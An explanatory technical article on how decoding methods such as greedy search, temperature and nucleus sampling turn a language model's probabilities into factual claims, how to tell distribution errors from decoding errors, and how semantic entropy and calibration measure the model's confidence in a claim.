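# Decoding strategies and the gap between what a language model predicts and what it claims

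## How a model's next-word probabilities become a stated claim

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to produce the text that contains the model's claims about the world. Researchers call a plausible but false claim a hallucination. A hallucination can occur because the model gave the false claim a higher probability than the truth, or because decoding selected the false claim even though the model gave the truth a higher probability.

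A distribution error is a false claim that is at least as probable under the model as any alternative. A decoding error is a false claim that the model outputs even though it gave the true claim a higher probability. Better decoding can prevent a decoding error, but a distribution error calls for a better model, better information in the prompt, or no answer.

### From text to probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the usual size of a vocabulary as ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. From the context, meaning the prompt and everything generated so far, a neural network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax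 converts them into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 0.47 higher than another's is always 1.6 times as probable. Because an exponential is never zero, every token gets some probability, even one that would make no sense in context. Together, these probabilities form the model's predictive distribution.

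Decoding picks one token from the distribution and appends it to the context. The network then computes a new distribution for the next position, and the cycle repeats until decoding picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the predictive distribution covers complete texts as well as single tokens. Once picked, a token stays in the context, and the network uses it to compute the next distribution in the same way whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.001.

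Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the texts in a very large collection. Aboulalaâ describes the target of this process as the relative frequency of a sequence among all passages of its length in the language, and concludes that high probability "means typical, not correct". Nothing in the training objective refers to the world. People write down many true things, so the typical continuation is often correct, but it can be wrong where a mistake is common in writing.

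### Ways of choosing a token

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. It involves no randomness, but it can miss the most probable text because it picks each token without accounting for the ones that follow. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A, so its text has a probability of at most 0.30, while the most probable text starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

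Beam search reduces this problem by tracking several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them, adds up the logarithms of each text's token probabilities and keeps the few texts with the highest sums. Every added token lowers the sum, which favours short texts, so implementations usually correct for length. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the sum by the length of the text raised to a power between 0.6 and 1.

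Sampling draws the next token at random according to its probability. Most systems reshape the distribution before the draw. One way is temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

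Two other methods cut off the distribution's tail, its improbable end. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The size of this set varies with context. It may contain one token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "The story begins with", so no fixed $k$ suits both.

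*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives both greedy decoding and temperature sampling from one objective. The objective adds the expected score of the chosen token to a term that rewards spreading probability across tokens, and neither term measures whether the text is true. If the second term is $T$ times the entropy, a standard measure of spread, the best solution is exactly the temperature formula above, and at $T = 0$ it is greedy decoding.

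### Why sampling replaced maximisation

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that searching for the most probable text works badly for open-ended writing, so probability is a poor measure of quality. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, about 74% of the texts ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times, compared with 29% under beam search with 16 parallel texts and 0.28% in human writing.

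Sampling from the full distribution stopped the repetitive loops but caused a different failure. In a continuation of a news item about stranded whales, the generated text described a mass migration of an animal called the "umidauda", which does not exist.

Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so greedy decoding cannot escape a loop. They traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability but together have too large a share. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a tail that holds 3% of the probability. Over 500 tokens, the model would draw from that tail 15 times on average and almost certainly at least once, and everything after that draw has to continue from a stray word.

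People do not write the most probable text either. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Under GPT-2, the human texts had a perplexity of 12.4, compared with 1.5 for greedy decoding and 22.7 for unrestricted sampling. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ came closest of the methods tested, at 13.1. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people don't write the most probable text because they avoid stating the obvious. Part of the explanation is statistical, though. Aboulalaâ uses the analogy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. All heads is the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses, but it occurs fewer than three times in 100,000 trials, and an ordinary sequence contains about ten tails.

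These tests measured how closely generated text resembles human writing, not its accuracy. Even the nucleus sample about the whales changed subject to petrels. Separate experiments have tested whether the same settings make a model's answers more or less accurate.

The finding about loops also holds better for some newer models than for others. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but a good deal in open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training data, looped in 4%. If the small model had learned the larger one's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more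 often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in the learned distribution. Raising the temperature broke most of the loops without correcting the underlying probabilities, and the small model's responses remained longer than the larger model's.

Users of the leading commercial models can now rarely change these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Google has ignored all three settings since Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to reject them in later models. Its earlier *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advised against temperatures below 1 because they could cause looping. The companies still run decoding on their servers,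 but outsiders who want to vary it need an older model or one with downloadable weights.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters returned 80 different texts, which agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the top candidates are almost tied, but one changed token alters the context for every later token. Two different answers at temperature 0 therefore do not prove that the system was sampling.

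### A worked example: the year of birth

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The painter was born in". It assigns probabilities of 0.40 to 1961, 0.25 to 1962, 0.20 to 1960, 0.10 to 1959, and 0.01 to each of five other years. (A real model may split a year into several tokens, but this example treats each year as one.) The table shows the chance of each year appearing in the text under different decoding settings.

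| Setting | 1961 | 1962 | 1960 | 1959 | Five other years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, the formula squares each probability. The squares add up to 0.273, so the most likely year's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.16/0.273, or 0.59. At temperature 2, the formula takes square roots, which raises the five stray years' combined share of the draws from 5% to 21%. For the nucleus, the first three years add up to only 0.85, so the nucleus also includes 1959, for a total of 0.95. Dividing 0.40 by 0.95 gives the most likely year a probability of 0.42.

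Suppose the painter was born in 1962. Greedy decoding will never produce the correct year, however often a user asks. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the correct year slightly less likely (0.23 instead of 0.25) and the most likely wrong year much more likely. Top-k with $k = 2$ happens to help because it removes seven of the eight wrong years and keeps the correct one, but it would have removed the correct year if the painter had been born in 1960. 1962 does not overtake 1961 in any row, and no other temperature or cut-off would change that, since all these methods preserve the tokens' order of probability.

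If the true year is 1961, the same settings rank in the opposite order. Greedy decoding is right every time, while plain sampling at temperature 1 is wrong in 60% of its answers, all of them decoding errors. The order reverses because sharpening makes the most probable answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is true.

Greedy decoding avoids errors that come from an unlucky draw, but when a false answer is the most probable one, greedy decoding repeats it every time. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) associates sampling with a greater risk of incorrect or nonsensical output and calls this "a problem which is not present in *greedy decoding*". That is right only about the first kind of error. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) is more accurate in saying that temperature doesn't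 change the model's knowledge, only how far decoding explores the distribution.

### Texts, claims and sincerity

Decoding selects a text, and a claim is what that text asserts. Different texts can make the same claim, as "She was born in 1961" and "Her year of birth was 1961" do. The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so the most probable wording may not express the most probable claim. Measuring that sum requires separate methods, as does checking calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right.

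The meaning of these probabilities also depends on the kind of model. GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to predict text. If it gives 1961 a probability of 0.40, that is an estimate that about 40% of texts with this beginning would continue with 1961. The assistants people now use are post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards for correct solutions. This training changes the distribution, so a probability of 0.40 also reflects which answers were rewarded and is no longer a forecast of what people would write. The decoding procedures work the same way on both kinds of model.

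A false claim can be sincere. A claim is false when it does not fit the facts, and insincere when the speaker does not believe it. Someone who misremembers a birthday says something false in good faith, and a liar with bad information may tell the truth by accident. Calling a model's answer of 1959 insincere because 1961 was more probable assumes that the distribution is something like a belief, which philosophers and computer scientists dispute. If it is, the greedy answer, "The painter was born in 1961", may also misrepresent that belief, because it expresses no doubt although the model assigned 60% of its probability to other years.

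## Deciding whether the distribution or the decoder produced an error

Surveys of hallucination disagree about which decoding settings cause it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures, because they concentrate on the most probable tokens and can produce wrong facts with confidence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists high temperatures and the randomness of sampling. Both can be right because the effect of a setting depends on whether the model ranks the true answer first, as the example of the painter's year of birth showed. To tell which explanation fits a given error, a tester has to look at the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

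### The procedure

The tester needs the false answer, the prompt that produced it and a reliable source for the true answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the prompt. This covers every token in the context, including hidden instructions and earlier turns, because a different context changes the probability of every answer. The tester also uses the model's original probabilities, at temperature 1 and with no cut-off.
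2. Find the most probable complete text that could follow the prompt.
3. Find the most probable claim, by grouping texts that mean the same thing and adding up the probabilities in each group.
4. Compare the claim the model stated with the most probable text, the most probable claim and the true claim.
5. Classify the error by whether the true claim had more probability than the stated one, and by which claim had the most.

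Greedy decoding is a quick way to look for the most probable text, but it can miss it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Window Decoding*, proved that this can happen even when a model has learned the probabilities perfectly. Under their assumptions, if a greedy text is less probable than the most probable text of the same length, then at some step even the top token had a noticeably low probability. Such a step only suggests that greedy decoding missed the most probable text, because it also occurs where several continuations are equally good. Tang and colleagues consider exact search intractable for modern vocabularies, even for texts under 100 tokens, and they approximate it with beam search. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that exact search is sometimes possible, and short factual answers are the easiest case.

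For the most probable claim, the tester computes

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in G_c} P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is a claim and $G_c$ is the set of all texts that express it. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines the probability of a meaning in this way and describes how to estimate it by sampling many answers and grouping them. The tester should settle the rules for grouping beforehand, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) does when it assigns a model's responses to possible answers to a scientific question. Otherwise a tester could regroup the texts until the preferred verdict came out.

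### The possible outcomes

| State of the distribution | How the false claim came out | Type of error | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true claim leads, and so does one of its wordings | A random draw landed on a less probable claim | Decoding error | Greedy decoding or a lower temperature |
| The true claim leads, but a false text ranks first because the true claim has many wordings | Decoding favoured the most probable text | Decoding error | Adding up wordings before choosing |
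| A false claim leads | Decoding followed the model's ranking | Distribution error | A better model or better information in the prompt |
| No claim has a clear lead | Decoding picked one of several weak candidates | Distribution error | An answer that expresses doubt, or no answer |

Some cases fit two rows. Suppose the painter was born in 1962, which had a probability of 0.25, and the model answered 1959, which had 0.10. This counts as a decoding error, because the true year was more probable than the stated one. But the most probable year was 1961, at 0.40, so greedy decoding would also have given a wrong year. When a false claim is the most probable, sampling can still produce a true one by chance, but the ranking is still wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even well-trained base models can be expected to make some errors of this kind, because fitting the distribution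 of the training text produces them.

The row without a leader is also open to dispute. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) compares how strongly parts of the prompt are associated with the false answer and the true one. It attributes the error to overconfidence when the false answer's association is much stronger, and to "decoding randomness" when the two are about equal, which typically happens when both are close to zero. Randomness determines which answer appears in that case, but removing it would only make the model give the same poorly supported answer every time. The underlying problem is that the distribution doesn't strongly support any answer. If a true claim has a probability of 0.12 and a false one 0.11, outputting the false one is technically a decoding error, but the true claim's lead is too small to rely on.

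A probe that takes less computation can show whether an answer has strong alternatives. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026), the decoder takes the greedy answer and then rejects further answers with the same meaning, which forces the model to try other continuations. When asked for the capital of France, the model kept returning to Paris through different token sequences. On another question, its answer changed from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. The probe measures how strongly the distribution supports an answer, so a widely repeated falsehood could pass it too.

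### When wordings compete

Suppose someone asks a model for the most populous country in North America. The model gives "United States" a probability of 0.18, "USA" 0.16 and "America" 0.14. It gives "Canada" 0.30, and the remaining 0.22 is spread over other texts. The most probable text is "Canada", but the three correct wordings add up to 0.48, so the true claim is more probable than the false one by 0.18.

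If each answer begins with a different token, greedy decoding always produces "Canada". Sampling at temperature 1 produces one of the three correct wordings 48% of the time and "Canada" 30% of the time. If every answer is a single token and the remaining 0.22 of the probability is split among 22 tokens at 0.01 each, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of "Canada" to 53% and reduces that of the correct wordings to 46%. Lowering the temperature favours a claim with one common wording over a claim with several less common ones, because it acts on each wording separately.

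Small differences in wording can reverse this result. If the correct answers were "The United States", "The USA" and "The US", the token "The" would have a probability of at least 0.48. Greedy decoding would then choose "The" over "Canada" and produce a correct answer, but only because it did not find the most probable complete text, which would still be "Canada".

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that unexamined texts cannot change which answer leads if their total probability is smaller than the lead. In their example, one answer has 0.55 and another 0.35, so the remaining 0.10 is too little to close the gap of 0.20. In the example of the most populous country, the remaining 0.22 is more than the lead of 0.18. If all of it belonged to other ways of saying "Canada", the false claim would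 win by 0.52 to 0.48, so the tester has to examine more texts. Finding one more correct wording at 0.03 would be enough, because the true claim would then have 0.51 and no other claim could match it.

In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues introduced this problem in tests where a model chooses between listed answers. When asked the same question about North America, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" in the list, "Canada" had the higher probability, although the two correct answers mean the same thing. To correct for rare wordings, the researchers divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of elementary science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on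 a set of common-sense questions.

These gains do not prove that competing wordings were the cause. Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with questions about causes and effects. Normally the model scores different endings, such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", after "The bar closed because". They reversed the sentences so that the model scored the same ending after each possible beginning, which meant no wordings competed. Accuracy under plain probability rose from 69.0% to 73.0% for a model with 1.6 billion parameters but fell from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest model. The reversed sentences may have been less natural, but competition was evidently not the main obstacle for the largest model on this test.

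Wiegreffe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing six models on three sets of questions. When they showed instruction-trained models the answer options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions. Prompts that moved more probability onto the listed options did not reliably improve accuracy, and two of the models were most accurate with the prompts that put the least probability on those options. But people usually ask questions without listing the possible answers, which gives a model many more wordings to divide its probability among.

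Splitting can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical texts that contained each problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a random error. In 87.4% of comparisons, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution over the error it had seen. But each problem had 12 possible errors on average, and when Krestnikov counted all of them, the correct solution held only 59.0% of the total probability. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give it 50%. A model with 26 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 89.2% of comparisons but gave it a share of only 44.1%, partly because some probability went to errors absent from its training data. A tester should therefore report each claim's share as well as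 its rank, because a true claim can be more probable than any single false one but less probable than all of them combined.

### Search errors and model errors

The distinction between decoder errors and distribution errors comes from machine translation, where they are called search errors and model errors. A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the model's most probable translation. A model error occurs when that translation is bad. For years researchers could only estimate how common search errors were, because they had no practical way to find the most probable translation.

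Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a model's most probable translation. The search starts from the probability of the translation that beam search found, then explores other partial translations. Because each added token lowers a translation's probability, the search can drop any partial translation that falls below the best complete one so far. The method was too slow for everyday use, but it worked on all 2,169 sentences of an English-German news test set.

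Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7% when it kept 10 partial translations at each step, and for 53.6% when it kept 100. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, revealed model errors that these search errors had hidden. It returned an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 under beam search to 2.1.

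Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models were biased towards short outputs. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original sentence, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira (2020), in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, proposed that beam search's mistakes help because they favour texts that spread information evenly, as human speakers tend to do. As evidence, they found that translation quality varied closely with how evenly a text spread its information, according to *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023).

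Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the fault lay in searching for the single most probable output. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and compared random samples with human translations. The samples largely matched the human texts in length, word choice and word order. Beam search output matched them less closely and was usually too short.

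Eikema and Aziz explain that a translation model spreads its probability over a huge number of acceptable texts. On sentences similar to the training data, 1,000 samples covered only 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. For most sentences, the empty string never appeared among the 1,000 samples, and where it did, it appeared 1.2 times on average. This is compatible with Stahlberg and Byrne's result, because a text with a probability of one in a thousand can rank first if every other text is less probable. But Eikema and Aziz did not show that the distribution was good throughout. On the separate test sets, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, while beam search scored 28.6. Choosing the sample most similar to the other samples scored 28.8.

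*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that the most probable text under a perfect model can be bad. For example, a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and the training data might replace a small share of abstracts with one of ten bad texts. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable once that share exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, although a sampler would almost never produce it. But sampling does worse if the model has learned from stories in which one word in ten contains a random spelling mistake, because nearly every sample has mistakes while the most probable story has none. By the same reasoning, decoding that seeks the most probable text is vulnerable to a false statement that many sources repeat in the same words, while sampling is more vulnerable when the sources make many different mistakes.

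Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on models with 7 billion parameters. For LLaMA, a base model, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 requests. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions or chat. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the request was usually for a fact with a single answer.

That pattern suggests how to apply the dispute to factual claims. Eikema and Aziz's defence works when the probability is spread over thousands of good texts, as in a translation or a biography. A random draw almost never produces the most probable text of that length, as Aboulalaâ's coin analogy illustrates. Comparing a sampled biography with the most probable one would therefore reveal little about why the sample gives a wrong birthplace, so the tester should examine the birthplace separately. But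 if a model assigns 40% of the probability to a false year when answering a short question, the model itself is at fault, because that year is too probable to be a rare text that happened to rank first.

Stahlberg and Byrne's argument also implies that a correct output does not prove that the model ranked the answers correctly. If the painter was born in 1962, sampling at temperature 1 gives the right year a quarter of the time, even though the model ranks 1961 first. A tester who saw only one of those correct answers would miss the error in the distribution.

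Checking the top-ranked text alone can also mislead. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that adding machine-made translations to the training data cut the share of sentences whose top-ranked output was empty from 64.7% to 0.93%. Other measures still showed considerable errors in how the model ranked translations. In the paper's wider tests, models ordered their ten most probable translations by quality hardly better than chance but did clearly better on random samples, so they could separate good translations from bad ones only roughly. If the same holds for factual answers, a narrow lead for the top claim over the second is weak evidence that it is the better one.

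### What the test requires

The test requires token probabilities or a large number of samples. With 20 samples, the standard error of the gap between the United States and Canada in the example above would be 0.19, slightly more than the gap itself. If a commercial service applies its own temperature or cut-off, the sample frequencies reflect the reshaped distribution rather than the model's original one. At temperature 0.5, a tester who counted answers would find that "Canada" was the most common and wrongly report a distribution error.

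Someone also has to decide which texts mean the same thing. A strict judge might exclude "America" because it can refer to the whole continent as well as the country, and this would cut the true claim's lead from 0.18 to 0.04. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a complete list of an answer's wordings is rarely available, so the sums are usually incomplete.

The result holds only for the prompt tested. Holtzman and colleagues asked models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, using 15 different prompt templates. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 72.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points across templates. The most probable claim under one phrasing of a question may therefore not be the most probable under another, and rewording the prompt may remove an error that no decoder could have avoided with the original. The test also misses correct answers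 that researchers can find only in a model's internal activations. If such an answer has little probability as output, the test classifies the error as a distribution error.

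## Measuring how much probability a model gives to each claim

Nobody can list every wording of a claim, so testers usually estimate the claim's probability by sampling. They ask the model the same question many times at temperature 1 with no cut-off, group the answers by meaning and calculate each group's share. If 9 of 20 answers say in some form that the painter was born in 1961, the estimated probability of that claim is 0.45. The shares show which claims the model is more likely to make, but claims with a share of 0.45 are not necessarily true 45% of the time. Whether they are depends largely on how developers trained the model.

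### Sampling and grouping

In $n$ samples, the share of a claim with probability $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 samples and a true probability of one half, the standard error is 0.11, so about 95% of estimates fall within 22 percentage points of the true value. With 50 samples the margin is 14 points, and reducing it to 5 points requires almost 400 samples.

The leading claim's share is also too high on average. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the tester picks the claim that appeared most often in the sample, which is partly due to luck. If two claims each have a probability of 0.5, the larger share in 20 samples averages 0.59. To remove this bias, they choose the leading claim from one half of the samples and measure its share in the other half.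 With a small sample, the tester can still pick the wrong claim. In the painter example, 1961 has a probability of 0.40 and 1962 has 0.25, yet about one in six sets of 20 answers would contain more 1962s than 1961s.

Grouping needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group. A language model checks each new answer against the first member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

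The judge can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the judge treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, although they agree. A judge that is too lenient hides real differences.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a single number for how widely a model's probability spreads across claims:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

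Semantic entropy is zero when every answer makes the same claim, even if the wording varies. Ten equally likely ways of saying "Paris" have an entropy of 2.3 if each text counts separately and 0 if they count as one claim. The painter's nine possible years have a semantic entropy of 1.50, the same as about 4.5 equally likely years.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They sampled ten answers per question from chat and instruction-trained versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, on five sets of questions. On average, a question the model got wrong had higher semantic entropy than one it got right in 79% of comparisons, compared with 69% for entropy computed over separate wordings and 50% for guessing. They sampled with a nucleus cut-off of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, which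 matters little for ranking questions by uncertainty but would bias an estimate of the probabilities themselves.

Semantic entropy cannot detect a false answer that the model gives every time. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), the share of falsely answered questions for which all ten or so samples fell into a single group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, semantic entropy separated false answers from true ones in only 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the set.

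Part of this failure probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues merged answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, and the financial summaries contained easily confused names. Using a measure that keeps small differences between answers instead of grouping them raised the score for GPT-5.4 on those summaries from 49% to 75%. Some of the apparently unanimous answers must therefore have differed in informative ways.

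### Why base models are calibrated

In 2022, researchers had good evidence of calibration only from tests in which an answer's wording could not affect its probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the largest models were given lettered options and answered with a letter, their probabilities closely matched how often they were right. The researchers did not expect this to hold without visible options, because a model would split its probability among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

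*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by meaning, using a collapsing function that assigns every possible text to a claim. A claim's probability is the total probability of all its wordings, and the model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely claim. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if its most likely claim is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

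Calibration in this sense differs from accuracy. A model that correctly answers only a tenth of a set of hard questions can be perfectly calibrated if it gives its leading claims a probability of about 0.1. Calibrated models therefore still make false claims, and researchers have proved that base models must make some.

The training objective is defined on text, so calibration at the level of claims is surprising. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by the loss that training minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. A model might give its leading claim 70% on questions where that claim is right only 60% of the time. If it lowered the probability of every wording of that claim by the same factor until they added up to 60%, its average loss would fall by about 0.023 per question, so training can easily correct this kind of miscalibration.

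The general correction gives each text $y$ that expresses the leading claim a new probability

$$\tilde{P}(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, e^{\tau(q)}$$

and leaves the other texts as they were before rescaling everything to sum to 1. Here $q$ is the semantic confidence, and $\tau$ is a function that sets the size of the adjustment at each level of confidence. In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is about −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no choice of $\tau$ would lower its loss.

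Two further steps of the explanation are only partly proved. One is the assumption that training a base model leaves no easily learned improvement unused, and the other concerns when this correction is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it may have to lower the probability of "The" at the start of "The capital of France is Paris". To lower it by the right amount, the model must be able to predict, before writing anything, how its probability divides among the claims, but it doesn't need to know which claim is true.

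This reasoning led to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained on rewards or preferences need not be calibrated, because that training minimises a different quantity. The same is true of models that reason step by step before answering, because they often cannot predict their final answer at the start.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for the mathematics problems, after a chain of reasoning. The researchers sampled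 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four sets, both when they gave short answers and when they answered in one sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A claim can be worded in many more ways in a full sentence than in a single word, so the similar results for both styles are good evidence that the calibration concerns claims rather than particular texts.

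Base models lost this calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the samples. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

To test the proposed cause, the researchers also trained a small add-on for Qwen base models of five sizes to output the distribution over final answers directly from the question. The original model was usually well calibrated where the add-on could learn this easily, and was poorly calibrated where it could not. All 15 cases came from GSM8K, so this evidence for the cause is weaker than the main results' evidence for the pattern.

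The results may not extend to every kind of factual question. The explanation assumes that the test questions resemble the text the model learned from, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on questions built around common misconceptions. A model can also be calibrated over a whole set of questions while being overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another.

### What post-training does to the shares

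Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The kind of training mattered for one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model and a version trained to predict example responses were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, was much worse calibrated.

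The painter example shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose that, given the model's evidence, 1961 is right 40% of the time and 1962 is right 25% of the time. Training on prediction penalises the model for any departure from those frequencies. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward rises as it moves probability from 1962 to 1961. The average is highest when the model answers 1961 every time, which is right in 40% of cases. Training in practice stops short of this extreme, but it pushes in that direction.

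Kadavath and colleagues had already found such overconfidence in a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Recomputing its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three sets of multiple-choice questions. That temperature turns a split of 95% to 5% between two options into 76% to 24%. Because the order of the options stays the same, this corrects the model's confidence but not its answers. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature could not undo.

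Later work has extended the repair. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) applies one temperature to all tokens to calibrate the probabilities of meanings. *SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical exam questions. It fits the temperature by comparing a model with its own base model, so it does not need questions with known answers.

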